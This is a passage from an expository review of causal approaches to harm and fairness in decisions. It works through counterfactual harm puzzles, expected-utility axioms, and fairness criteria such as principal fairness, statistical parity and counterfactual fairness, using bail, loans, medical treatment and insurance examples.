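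The theorem concerns detecting harm, and the two approaches can still lead to different decisions. If a man is unconscious and nobody knows what he would have chosen, a doctor who goes by averages gives him the drug, while a doctor who counts causing a death as three times as bad as failing to prevent one withholds it.

Both analyses also depend on combining a trial with a survey, which Dawid and Senn think is rarely safe. They cite the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, which had two parts: some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen, and others compared it with ibuprofen. The protocols were nearly identical, yet the patients in the two parts differed at the start, and even the outcomes for those who took lumiracoxib differed between the parts. The differences between a trial and a market survey could easily be larger.

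### Russian roulette and snakebites

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, are more sympathetic to "do no harm" but show that it can lead to an absurd choice. Someone has to play Russian roulette with a gun that kills with probability 1/6, and can switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose that being saved by the switch scores +0.5 and being killed by it scores −1, so that harm counts double. If the two guns' results are independent, the possibilities are:

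| With the first gun | With the second gun | Probability | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | −1 |

The expected score is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the player should keep the more dangerous gun. No sane player would.

Scoring only survival avoids the problem but gives up "do no harm". Gelman and Mikhaeil instead propose stochastic potential outcomes, in which each person has a probability of surviving under each option, not a fixed result. The player works out these probabilities before applying the double weight to any loss. Switching raises everyone's chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7, so nobody loses, and the score is 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = +1/84. Assuming that the second gun never kills anyone whom the first would have spared gives the same score.

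They then describe a medical case with the same numbers. An antidote to a deadly snakebite works for everyone except the 1/6 of people with a genetic condition. A new antidote works for everyone except the 1/7 with a different, unrelated condition. Doctors do not know who has either condition and can use only one antidote. Each patient's genes determine whether each antidote would work, so Gelman and Mikhaeil keep the original calculation, which gives switching a score of −1/21. Among 42,000 patients, the old antidote would fail 7,000 and the new one 6,000, but 5,000 of those 6,000 would have survived on the old one.

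Someone might keep the old antidote on the grounds that switching trades some people's lives for others' and reduces people's control over their own lives. The patients may disagree, because a patient who does not know their own genes faces a 1/6 chance of death with the old antidote and a 1/7 chance with the new one. The roulette player faces the same odds, so the patient has the same reason to switch.

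The two cases are also hard to tell apart. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose number is divisible by 7. Each customer's outcome is fixed, as with the snakebite, but the numbers are unrelated to anything important about the customers, so it could make sense to treat the outcomes as chance. With headaches, both traits and luck matter. Having migraine is a trait, while a treatment's success in other patients may be partly luck. Gelman and Mikhaeil would average over the luck and apply the extra weight for harm to differences between kinds of patient. An analyst must therefore decide which differences between people count as traits, and that decision can reverse the recommendation.

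Whether an outcome is truly random does not settle this. Pearl assumes that unobserved factors fix what would happen to each person under each option, while Dawid holds that counterfactuals often have no meaning without such factors. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) takes a middle position, rejecting the assumption that everything has a determining cause but still giving counterfactuals probabilities. If a model includes every real cause of an outcome and the rest is chance, the potential outcomes are independent. For the two guns, this gives the same probabilities as the table above. A player could thus accept that the spins are random and still arrive at −1/21. Averaging over chance before weighing harm is what changes the score to +1/84.

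### Three treatments in a circle

In the examples so far, people either live or die. Sawant and Stensrud show that a different problem can arise when outcomes have more than two values. They rank six outcomes for a patient with latent tuberculosis, from worst to best, and score them from 1 to 6: death within a year (1), extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3), latent tuberculosis (4), cure with side effects (5) and cure without side effects (6). The figures for the three options are invented:

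| Option | Worse result | Better result | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| B: strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| C: weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

The options have equal expected scores, so none causes interventionist harm relative to another. Counterfactual harm depends on how many patients would do worse on one option than on another.

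Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm patients who would get extensively resistant tuberculosis on the drugs but would otherwise have kept the latent form. Half of all patients get the resistant form on strong antibiotics. At most a sixth of all patients could both get it and have died untreated, so the drugs harm between 1/3 and 1/2. They benefit everyone else, because no patient has the same outcome under both options. The same reasoning gives the other two ranges:

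| Comparison | Share who do better on the first option | Share who do worse on it |
|---|---|---|
| B instead of A | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| C instead of B | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| C instead of A | 1/6 to 1/3 | 2/3 to 5/6 |

Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever the switch helps at least as many patients as it harms. The doctor will move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and from strong antibiotics to weak ones. But compared with no treatment, weak antibiotics harm at least twice as many patients as they help, so the doctor will then switch back to no treatment. The bounds imply this cycle no matter how the outcomes under different treatments are paired within patients.

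Sawant and Stensrud trace the circle to counting patients without regard to how much each gains or loses, so that avoiding death counts the same as avoiding nausea. The circle cannot arise when patients can only live or die and the doctor weighs benefit and harm equally, because every gain and every loss is then the same size.

Expected utility never ranks the treatment options in a circle, but the ranking depends on the scores given to the outcomes. If the six outcomes score 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. If they score 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the ranking reverses. Both sets of scores put the outcomes in the same order, so a doctor who adopts the interventionist approach still has to decide how much worse one outcome is than another.

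The formula of Richens and colleagues measures the size of harms and compares every option with one fixed default action. This gives each option a single score, so the ranking cannot be circular, although a different default may give a different ranking.

### A reply from the axioms

Both puzzles seem to show that counterfactual preferences are inconsistent. The usual standard of consistency comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that a person acts as if maximising expected utility if their preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms:

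- **Completeness:** they can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** if they like one gamble at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, they like the first at least as much as the third.
- **Independence:** if they prefer one gamble to another, they still do after mixing each, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.
- **Continuity:** if they rank three gambles in strict order, some mixtures of the best and worst are better than the middle one and others are worse.

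Koch, Imai and Strzalecki apply the same theorem to gambles whose results are described more fully. Each result lists the decision, all of the person's potential outcomes and the recorded covariates. For example, a result might be "the player switches and lives, but would have died with the first gun" rather than just "the player lives". They prove that preferences over these gambles satisfy the four axioms if and only if some expected counterfactual utility represents those preferences, so a doctor who counts harm double can be consistent.

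This also removes the circle among the tuberculosis treatments. On the fuller description, taking strong antibiotics instead of nothing is a different item from taking them instead of weak antibiotics. The three choices then compare six different items, which can be ranked without a circle. The circle appears only if one leaves out the alternatives and treats the choices as a ranking of three treatments.

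But a patient's medical record lists treatments and results, not the alternatives the doctor considered. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki restate a result from earlier work on regret that shows how much this shorter description rules out. Pairwise choices are guaranteed to avoid cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, only if the counterfactual utility is an ordinary utility plus a term that is the same whichever option one chooses. That term cannot affect the choice, so anyone whose decisions depend on counterfactuals could end up in a cycle in some set of pairwise choices.

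A decision-maker can avoid this by evaluating all the options together with a single utility function. The ranking of two options may then depend on a third that nobody can choose. In one of the paper's examples, option a always succeeds and option b succeeds half the time. Choosing a scores 1 if a third option would have failed, while choosing b scores 1 if b succeeds. On average, a scores higher than b (0.75 to 0.5) if the third option succeeds 25% of the time, but lower (0.25 to 0.5) if it succeeds 75% of the time. This utility function is artificial, but it satisfies all four axioms on the fuller description, which shows that the axioms are a weak constraint.

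### The same numbers in a bail hearing

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki argue that the roulette result seems absurd only because of the setting. In their version, a judge chooses between releasing an arrestee on a promise to return and imposing cash bail. Y = 1 means no rearrest before trial, which is good for both the public and the arrestee. If released, 5/6 of arrestees (83%) avoid rearrest, and under cash bail 6/7 (86%) do. If the two outcomes are independent, cash bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of arrestees and causes one for 12%. A judge who gives each rearrest caused twice the weight of each one prevented would release everyone, and many people would find that reasonable, because the state should be slow to use coercion.

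The example is less convincing than it looks, because cash bail burdens even people whose behaviour it does not change, and an ordinary utility can include this burden. Bail lowers the rearrest rate by only 1/42, or 2.4 percentage points, so a judge who thinks that imposing it is more than 1/42 as bad as a rearrest would also choose release, without considering any counterfactuals. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki themselves note that an ordinary utility that puts enough weight on the burden gives this answer.

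The 12% figure also assumes that a person's outcome if released is independent of their outcome on bail. People who stay out of trouble when released probably tend to do so on bail too, which would make the share harmed smaller. With harm counted double, release is better only if bail causes a rearrest for more than 1 arrestee in 42.

They also object to stochastic potential outcomes as a way of repairing the roulette example. A utility defined for people who either live or die does not determine what to do with probabilities. One can write the score for switching as "0.5 if the second gun does better, −1 if it does worse", or as

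0.5(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁),

where y₀ and y₁ are 1 if the player lives with the first and second gun. The two versions agree whenever y₀ and y₁ are 0 or 1. With survival probabilities of 5/6 and 6/7 in their place, the first gives +0.5 and the second −1/21, so they recommend different guns. The objection applies to Gelman and Mikhaeil's own version too, which multiplies the weights by the change in probability and gives +1/84.

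A second objection is that with two options the repair gives the same advice as maximising survival, so the extra weight on harm no longer matters. This is true when everyone has the same probabilities, but not in cases like the headache example, where a new treatment lowers the chance of success for one kind of patient and raises it for another. Gelman and Mikhaeil would still give the loss more weight in such cases.

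The third objection is that the repaired utility violates the independence axiom. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki show this with two populations. Switching saves everyone in the first, which they score as 0.5, and kills everyone in the second, which they score as 0. A mixture of 40% from the first and 60% from the second also scores 0, because switching lowers the average survival rate, but independence requires the mixture to score higher than the second population alone. However, this counterexample depends on their scoring. With Gelman and Mikhaeil's weights, the second population scores −1 and the mixture −0.2, so the mixture scores higher, as the axiom requires.

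### Consistent preferences that may still be wrong

People seem to care about what might have happened. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki discuss experiments in which most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No ordinary utility that depends only on the money can explain both choices, because the second pair is the first with every probability divided by four. A utility that includes regret can explain them, since losing the gamble hurts more when the alternative was a sure $3,000. These experiments are not evidence that a hospital or court should act on such preferences.

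The four axioms cannot settle that question either. A doctor who wants to maximise survival satisfies them, and so does a doctor who would let 1,000 more snakebite patients die to avoid switching antidotes. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki accept this because they leave the choice of utility to the decision-maker.

Sarvet and Stensrud warn that if policymakers maximise a counterfactual utility when the outcome is death, in general "more people will die". They also note that nobody can directly check how well such a policy has worked, because patients almost never learn their principal stratum.

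## Principal fairness compared with statistical parity

Nobody can see an individual arrestee's principal stratum, but one can still ask whether a court treats people in the same stratum alike, whatever their race. Principal fairness requires this. The idea behind it is that a decision-maker should not discriminate among people whom the decision would affect in the same way. In symbols,

Pr(D | R, A) = Pr(D | R),

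where D is the decision, R the principal stratum and A the protected attribute. In the bail example, D = 1 means detention and Y = 1 means a new crime, which is bad for the public. The court must then detain the same proportion of safe arrestees in every racial group, and the same must hold separately for preventable, dangerous and backlash arrestees.

Imai and Jiang relate principal fairness to individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. Individual fairness usually measures similarity by observed traits such as age and criminal record, while principal fairness measures it by potential outcomes. Two arrestees with the same observed traits can therefore count as different if detention would prevent one from committing a crime but would not change whether the other commits one.

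Principal fairness applies only to groups. A court that detains half the preventable arrestees of each race and releases the other half satisfies the definition, because the proportion detained is the same for each race. It would also satisfy the definition if it chose whom to detain by lottery.

The definition also applies outside courts. *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* (2025) uses it to compare teachers' recommendations for secondary-school tracks made with and without test scores, with immigrant background and socioeconomic status as the protected attributes.

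### A fair court whose records look unfair

Imai and Jiang illustrate the definition with two invented groups of 500 arrestees:

| Stratum | Group A | Detained | Group B | Detained | Detention rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 150 | 120 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Preventable | 140 | 70 | 160 | 80 | 50% |
| Backlash | 60 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Safe | 150 | 30 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
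| Total | 500 | 250 | 500 | 220 | |

Principal fairness holds exactly, because the court detains each type of arrestee at the same rate in both groups. The court is not especially good at preventing crime, since it detains dangerous arrestees, whose behaviour detention does not change, more often than preventable ones.

An auditor would see only the court's records:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
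| Detained, new crime | 150 | 100 |
| Detained, no new crime | 100 | 120 |
| Released, new crime | 100 | 100 |
| Released, no new crime | 150 | 180 |

Statistical parity fails because the court detains 50% of group A and 44% of group B. Calibration fails because 60% of the people detained from group A commit a new crime, compared with 45% from group B. Among those released, the rates are 40% and 36%. Accuracy fails because, among people who commit a new crime, the court detained 60% of those in group A and 50% of those in group B. Among people who commit none, it detained 40% of those in each group.

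These gaps arise because the groups contain different mixtures of strata. Preventable and backlash arrestees together make up 40% of each group, and the court detains half of them. Dangerous arrestees make up 30% of group A and 20% of group B, while safe arrestees make up 30% of group A and 40% of group B. The court detains 80% of dangerous arrestees and 20% of safe ones, so these differences produce the whole six-point gap in detention. The accuracy gap arises in a similar way, because dangerous arrestees, whom the court usually detains, make up 60% of the people with a new crime in group A but only 50% in group B.

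Statistical parity can also hold when principal fairness fails, as in the earlier example of a judge who made opposite errors in two identical groups. Therefore, neither criterion implies the other.

### When the criteria agree

Imai and Jiang prove that principal fairness implies all three statistical criteria if every group has the same distribution of strata. To see why, take the share of a group that is detained and commits a new crime. These people are either dangerous or backlash, so under principal fairness

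Pr(D = 1, Y = 1 | A) = Σ Pr(D = 1 | r) × Pr(r | A),

where r runs over those two strata. Principal fairness makes the first factor equal across groups, and the theorem's condition does the same for the second. The same reasoning covers the other three rows of the court's records. Since an auditor calculates every statistical criterion from those four rows, all the criteria hold.

This condition differs from the more common one in work on risk scores, which is that the groups have equal recorded outcome rates. As the earlier example showed, a judge's errors can make recorded rates differ even when the groups are identical.

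When recorded rates do differ, the statistical criteria conflict. In Imai and Jiang's example, 50% of group A and 40% of group B commit a new crime, so parity and calibration could not both hold. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure this conflict for risk scores that match actual frequencies in the whole population. They add two gaps between groups: the difference in outcomes among people with the same score, and the difference in scores among people with the same outcome. With suitable weights, the total equals the score's mean squared error times the difference between a group's share of the people with Y = 1 and its share of those with Y = 0.

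In the example, Group A makes up 56% of the people who commit a new crime and 45% of those who do not, a difference of about 10 points. A score with a mean squared error of 0.2 would therefore have a total of 0.02, and halving the error would halve the total. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in this sum, so the total can be small even when the gaps are large. A score that predicts recorded crime more accurately may also be no better at distinguishing preventable arrestees from dangerous ones.

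The converse of Imai and Jiang's theorem is false without a further assumption. Suppose two groups each have 25 people in every stratum, and the judge makes exactly opposite decisions in them:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, new crime | 25 dangerous | 25 backlash |
| Detained, no new crime | 25 safe | 25 preventable |
| Released, new crime | 25 preventable | 25 dangerous |
| Released, no new crime | 25 backlash | 25 safe |

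The records are identical, so all three statistical criteria hold. Yet in every stratum the judge detains everybody in one group and nobody in the other. Detention changes the behaviour of everyone detained in group B but of nobody in group A.

Monotonicity rules this out. If detention never causes a crime, there are no backlash arrestees, so everyone who is released and commits no new crime is safe, and everyone who is detained and still commits one is dangerous. If the strata are also equally common in both groups, and the groups' recorded decisions and outcomes match, then the detention rates for safe and dangerous arrestees must match too. Because the overall detention rates match, so must the rates for preventable arrestees. Imai and Jiang show that when monotonicity holds and the strata are equally common in both groups, principal fairness is equivalent to the three statistical criteria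 together. Statistical parity alone is still not enough, because two groups can have equal detention rates but opposite errors.

### Comparing people by one potential outcome

Counterfactual equalized odds is a related criterion that uses only the outcome under a baseline decision. With release as the baseline, it requires

Pr(D | Y(0), A) = Pr(D | Y(0)).

This criterion requires the court to detain the same proportion of every group among arrestees who would commit a new crime if released, and likewise among those who would not. It came out of two papers on risk scores, *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) and *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020), which apply it to the score rather than the decision. If a score meets the criterion, the decisions will too, provided that decision-makers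 use only the score and information that is unrelated to race and to the score among people with the same Y(0), the outcome if released.

The argument for a baseline of no intervention is that a risk score should predict what will happen if nobody intervenes. Coston and colleagues imagine teachers who use a model to find students likely to fail an exam (Y = 1). Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Even if the model perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor, comparing its predictions with the actual exam results will show more false positives for boys, because some of the boys it flagged passed with a tutor's help.

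Coston and colleagues found the same problem in more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Y = 1 meant that someone reported the child again within six months, and the baseline was not to investigate. A model that predicted risk without investigation seemed calibrated differently by race when judged by recorded outcomes, because calls about black families more often led to an investigation, which lowered the later risk. Once they adjusted for investigations, the model was well calibrated for both black and white families. This adjustment assumes that the data include everything that affected both the screening decision and the risk.

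A simulation by Mishler and colleagues shows how a score that satisfies the ordinary accuracy criterion can hurt the group that needs more help. Without a tutor, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail. The school was already tutoring 60% of the minority students who would otherwise fail, and 40% of the majority students who would. In both groups, the score picks out 80% of the students who failed and 10% of those who passed. If tutoring always works, these figures imply that the score picks out 38% of the minority students who need a tutor, compared with 52% of the majority students who do. The rate is lower for minority students because tutoring had already helped a larger share of those who needed it, and the records show them as passing. A school that relied on the score alone would give minority students less help than before.

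The court in Imai and Jiang's example does not satisfy counterfactual equalized odds. Among arrestees who would commit a new crime if released, it detains 190 of 290 in group A (66%) and 160 of 260 in group B (62%). Among those who would not, it detains 60 of 210 in group A (29%) and 60 of 240 in group B (25%). Arrestees who would offend if released are either dangerous or preventable. The court detains the dangerous ones more often, and they make up 52% of these arrestees in group A but 38% in group B.

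Whether this gap is unfair depends on what justifies the decision. Mishler and colleagues point out that child welfare workers must investigate every case where a child seems to be in danger, whether or not investigating is likely to help. Two children at equal risk then have an equal claim to an investigation, and Y(1) is irrelevant. But if the purpose of detention is to prevent a crime, it matters whether detention would prevent it, and Y(0) alone does not show that.

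Principal fairness and counterfactual equalized odds coincide if everyone has the same outcome under the intervention. For example, if detention prevents all new crime, every arrestee is either preventable or safe, and Y(0) determines which. More generally, principal fairness implies counterfactual equalized odds if Y(1) is independent of the protected attribute among people with the same Y(0). This condition fails in the earlier example because the share of dangerous people among those who would offend if released differs between the groups.

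Not every decision has an obvious baseline. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) uses a college admissions example in which D = 1 means admission and Y = 1 means earning a degree from any college, which is good for the applicant. The paper takes admission as the baseline and compares applicants who would graduate if admitted. The choice of baseline can matter a lot. If one takes detention as the baseline for Imai and Jiang's court, the detention rate among those who would offend in custody is 71% in both groups, and among the others it is 34% in group A and 33% in group B. This removes most of the disparity without changing any of the court's decisions.

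Principal fairness doesn't need a baseline decision, but testing it usually takes stronger assumptions than testing counterfactual equalized odds. Unconfoundedness is enough to test counterfactual equalized odds, provided each kind of person has some chance of receiving the baseline decision. For principal fairness, auditors usually need monotonicity as well. In Imai and Jiang's example, an auditor who wrongly assumed monotonicity would count backlash arrestees as safe. Even with correct crime rates under release and detention, the auditor would calculate that the court detains 29% of safe arrestees in group A and 25% in group B, and would conclude that a fair court discriminates.

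### The case for statistical parity

Statistical parity avoids such errors because it requires only a count of decisions. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, of the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, see this as the reason many official frameworks use it (*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, 2026). Their example of selective labels is an investigation of whether students were entitled to government grants.

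Parity also has an advantage where outcome data exist but are unreliable. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) notes that parity does not depend on any "ground truth", and that discrimination in employment, housing, credit and criminal justice is well documented. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) argues that treating all racial groups as equally likely to reoffend is the most suitable approach when there is no information to measure how their rates really differ.

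Suppose two groups of 100 arrestees each contain 40 people who would commit a new crime if released, and detention prevents all crime. The police would record every one of these crimes in group A but only half of them in group B. A judge detains exactly the people whose release would lead to a recorded crime, 40 from group A and 20 from group B. If the outcome is recorded crime, principal fairness holds, because the judge treats people with the same potential outcomes alike in both groups. If the outcome is actual crime, it fails, because the judge detains everyone in group A who would commit a crime if released but only half of such people in group B. An auditor checking statistical parity would notice the problem, since the judge detains 40% of group A and 20% of group B.

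A second argument for parity is that it measures the loss of freedom in jail, a burden that Y leaves out. In Imai and Jiang's example, the court jails 30 more people from group A than from group B, which matters to anyone concerned about how jail affects families and neighbourhoods. However, parity does not show which people bear the burden, and group B has more safe people in jail, with 40 compared with 30 in group A.

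The moral argument concerns why groups differ. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss an example from Reuben Binns in which women have been less likely than men to repay loans. One possible reason is that lenders gave men more time to pay. The records would then be misleading, because men and women who were equally good at repaying ended up with different ones. Another possible reason is that women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder. The records would then be correct, but women may still be disadvantaged by unjust social arrangements for which they are not responsible. On this view, a lender who predicts repayment correctly can still treat women unjustly.

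In *Group Fairness* (2021), Räz re-examines two influential papers that argued against parity and finds their case "rather weak". *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) is more cautious. It accepts that parity might be closer to fair where historical mistreatment explains the differences between groups, but favors finding out why the groups differ and including the harms of past injustice directly in the fairness criterion.

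### What equal rates can cost

*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes two standard criticisms of statistical parity. It can be too weak, because a decision-maker can select people carefully in one group and carelessly in another as long as the proportions selected match. It can also be too strong, because it rules out even perfect predictions when the groups' outcomes differ.

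Bargh and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an invented bank that selects mortgage applications for closer review. Y = 1 means the applicant would repay on time, which is good for both the applicant and the bank. A third of the 6,000 older applicants, who have long been in the housing market, would repay, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 younger applicants. If the bank selects 70% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not in each group, it selects 43% of all older applicants and 34% of all younger ones. To select 30% of each group while still selecting 70% of those who would repay, it must select 10% of the older applicants who would not repay and 26% of the younger ones. A younger applicant who would not repay is then more than twice as likely to be selected as an older one.

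In general, let p be the share of a group that would repay, t the selection rate among those people and f the rate among everyone else. The overall selection rate is pt + (1 − p)f. If t and f are the same in both groups, the overall rates are equal only if

(p₀ − p₁)(t − f) = 0.

The bank can satisfy both principal fairness and statistical parity only if the same share of each group would repay or if t = f, in which case it selects repayers no better than chance. The same algebra applies to bail if detention prevents all crime, with p as the preventable share and t and f as the detention rates for preventable and safe arrestees. The court can then satisfy both criteria only if the groups have equal preventable shares or it detains preventable and safe arrestees at the same rate. With four strata, both criteria can also hold if differences between the groups' shares of each stratum happen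 to cancel out in the overall detention rates.

The effect of parity on crime depends on whose treatment changes. Imai and Jiang's court could achieve parity by releasing 30 more people from group A. If these were preventable arrestees, there would be 30 more crimes. If they were dangerous arrestees, the number of crimes would stay the same, and if they were the 30 backlash arrestees in detention, it would fall by 30. The court cannot see which stratum each person belongs to, so it cannot simply choose the best of these options. There is also no strong general evidence that equalising groups is inefficient. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* quotes a review by the economists Harry Holzer and David Neumark, who judged the efficiency case against affirmative action "weak at best".

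Hertweck and colleagues test the moral argument for parity with two invented cases. In the first, a mother's exposure to polluted air raises her child's risk of a painful congenital disease that is otherwise equally likely in all groups. Because of discrimination, mothers in one group more often live near chemical factories, so more of their children have the disease. A treatment during pregnancy cures it but gives the child monthly migraines, and a perfect test shows which children need it. Doctors treat more children in the disadvantaged group, which violates parity. Achieving parity would mean leaving a sick child untreated or giving migraines to a healthy one, so nobody would have reason to want it, even though injustice caused the difference.

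In the second case, drones sent out after a flood save more lives in a crowded city than in its suburbs. One group lives mostly in the city and the other mostly in the suburbs, and a system that maximises the number of people rescued makes the city group perhaps ten times as likely to be saved. The difference in where the groups live is not the result of injustice. Hertweck and colleagues still think the suburban group should have a better chance, although they would balance this against the total number of lives saved.

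Principal fairness fits both judgements. In every group, the doctors treat all the children who would benefit and no others. Among people whom a drone would save, the drones reach those in one group much more often than those in the other. This suggests that parity seems right in the flood case because everyone there has the same need.

### When the decision-maker cannot see who would benefit

*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) makes a different criticism of principal fairness. In its invented example, doctors decide which cancer patients should have surgery (D = 1), and Y = 1 means the patient survives for two years. Surgery harms no one, and it saves a share w/3 of patients whose illness has severity w, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is true for both sexes, but men tend to be more severely ill.

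If the doctors knew everyone's stratum, principal fairness would seem natural. With 100 men and 100 women whom surgery would save, and capacity for 100 operations, they could operate on 50 of each. In practice they know only severity, so they operate on everyone whose severity is above 0.5. Among patients whom surgery would save, 7/8 of the men but only half of the women get it. This violates principal fairness, even though the rule is the same for both sexes and makes the best use of the doctors' capacity.

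To give surgery to 7/8 of the women it would save, the doctors would have to lower the cut-off for women to about 0.22. At that severity, surgery saves about 7 patients in 100, compared with 17 in 100 at the men's cut-off. If operations were scarce, some men would have to give up places to women who were less likely to benefit.

Plecko and Bareinboim instead propose benefit fairness, which requires equal treatment rates among people with the same expected benefit, as estimated from what the decision-maker knows. The surgery rule satisfies this requirement while giving surgery to 75% of men and 25% of women. Plecko and Bareinboim accept that discrimination could cause some of the difference in benefit, and in that case they would strengthen the requirement.

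The example shows that a violation of principal fairness does not prove that the doctors favoured men. There is still a shortfall for women, because half of the women whom surgery would save do not get it. A hospital that learned this would have reason to look for a better test of who benefits, particularly at low severity. Comparing men and women whose conditions are equally severe would make the violation disappear, but someone would have to decide whether it is legitimate to hold severity fixed.

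### Unequal strata and past injustice

In Imai and Jiang's causal model, race has no direct effect on a person's stratum, and they do not claim that some races are inherently more dangerous. Slavery, segregation laws and other historical processes affect parents' circumstances and an arrestee's own experiences, which in turn affect the stratum. Imai and Jiang therefore expect the distribution of strata to differ between groups in many applications.

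A court that satisfies principal fairness can therefore perpetuate past injustice. If discrimination is why a larger share of group A's arrestees are dangerous, it is also why the court's detention rate is six percentage points higher for that group. The judge adds no discrimination among people in the same stratum, but the community still has more of its members in jail. This difference in detention rates violates statistical parity even though the court satisfies principal fairness.

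The strength of this objection depends on what the decision does for the people selected. In the congenital disease example, injustice increases the number of children who need treatment, and principal fairness directs more treatment to the group that suffered the injustice. In the bail example, principal fairness allows more people from that group to be detained. In Binns's loan example, single parenthood leaves fewer women able to benefit from credit, so a lender that follows principal fairness would lend to fewer women. The objection is strong for bail and loans but weak for medical treatment. Even where it is strong, parity may be a poor remedy, since a loan that a single parent cannot repay does not make up for the circumstances that make repayment hard.

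Principal fairness also depends on which outcome defines the strata. Suppose two groups each have 100 arrestees, none of whom would commit a new crime if released. In each group, 50 have a job that they would lose if detained, and 50 have no job. A judge detains 20 people from each group, but takes only people with jobs from group A and only people without jobs from group B. Statistical parity holds, because the judge detains 20% of each group. Principal fairness also holds with new crime as the outcome, because all the arrestees are in the same stratum. With job loss as the outcome, principal fairness fails, because the judge detains 40% of the people who would lose a job in group A and none of those in group B.

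One could define strata by both outcomes at once, but two binary outcomes under two decisions give 16 strata instead of four. Each outcome would also need its own monotonicity assumption. If Y = 1 means losing a job, the plausible assumption is that detention never prevents job loss, or Y(1) ≥ Y(0) for everyone, which is the reverse of the assumption for new crime.

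## Testing whether race or sex affects the decision

Principal fairness compares people whom a decision would affect in the same way. Another approach is to test, for one person at a time, whether a different race or sex would have changed the decision. The protected attribute A is now the cause, and the decision D is its effect. Each person has a potential decision D(a) for every value a of the attribute. A black arrestee's record contains the actual decision, but not the one the same person would have received if white.

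For this comparison, an auditor must say what the same person would have been like with a different race. The comparison does not require Y(0) or Y(1), so the auditor does not need to know whether detention would prevent a crime.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair if changing the protected attribute, along with everything it causes, would not change the decision. In symbols,

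P(D(a) = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a′) = d | X = x, A = a)

for every decision d and every other value a′, where X stands for the person's other recorded characteristics. Both sides describe the same people, who have attribute a and characteristics x. Changing the attribute on the right-hand side may also change characteristics that depend on it.

One of their examples is a car insurer. Members of one racial group are more likely to drive red cars, and so are aggressive drivers of any race. The groups drive equally well, and the insurer cannot observe aggressiveness. To put numbers on this, suppose groups A and B are the same size and half of each drives aggressively. Aggressive drivers cost the insurer €1,000 a year and careful ones cost nothing. A driver's taste for red cars is a score, with one point for aggressive driving and one for belonging to group B. An insurer that knows only the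 score charges the average cost of drivers with that score:

| | Score in group A | Premium | Score in group B | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful driver | 0 | €0 | 1 | €500 |
| Aggressive driver | 1 | €500 | 2 | €1,000 |

Testing the premium of a careful driver from group B takes three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer the unobserved factors from the record. A score of 1 in group B means that the person drives carefully.
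2. **Action:** change the group to A and leave the driving style alone.
3. **Prediction:** recalculate everything that depends on the group. The score falls to 0 and the premium to €0.

The premium depends on race even though the insurer never records it. If the insurer recorded race, it could subtract the extra point from group B's scores, then charge every careful driver nothing and every aggressive driver €1,000. That would satisfy counterfactual fairness. Leaving race out of a model can therefore introduce unfairness.

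The first step is harder with real data, because many combinations of unobserved factors may fit the same record. The analyst then needs a full causal model to work out how likely each combination is.

The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to use only information that the protected attribute does not affect. The definition can rule out even perfect predictions. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away qualified workers of one race, and some of those workers would default on a loan as a result. A bank that refuses exactly the people who would default satisfies principal fairness but violates counterfactual fairness, because some of the people it refuses would have had a job, and a loan, if they had been of another race.

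### Following a single path

Path-specific fairness counts only the effects of race that pass along chosen causal paths. Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate it with college admissions. In their example, race affects an applicant's educational opportunities, which affect both preparation for college and the score on an admissions test. Preparation also affects the score. The admissions committee sees only race and the score.

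The committee might accept the effect of race that passes through preparation but object to the path that runs from race through opportunities and test score to the decision, which may reflect test coaching or cultural bias in the test. One can calculate what would happen if race changed along that path alone by using the other race's values on the path and the actual values everywhere else.

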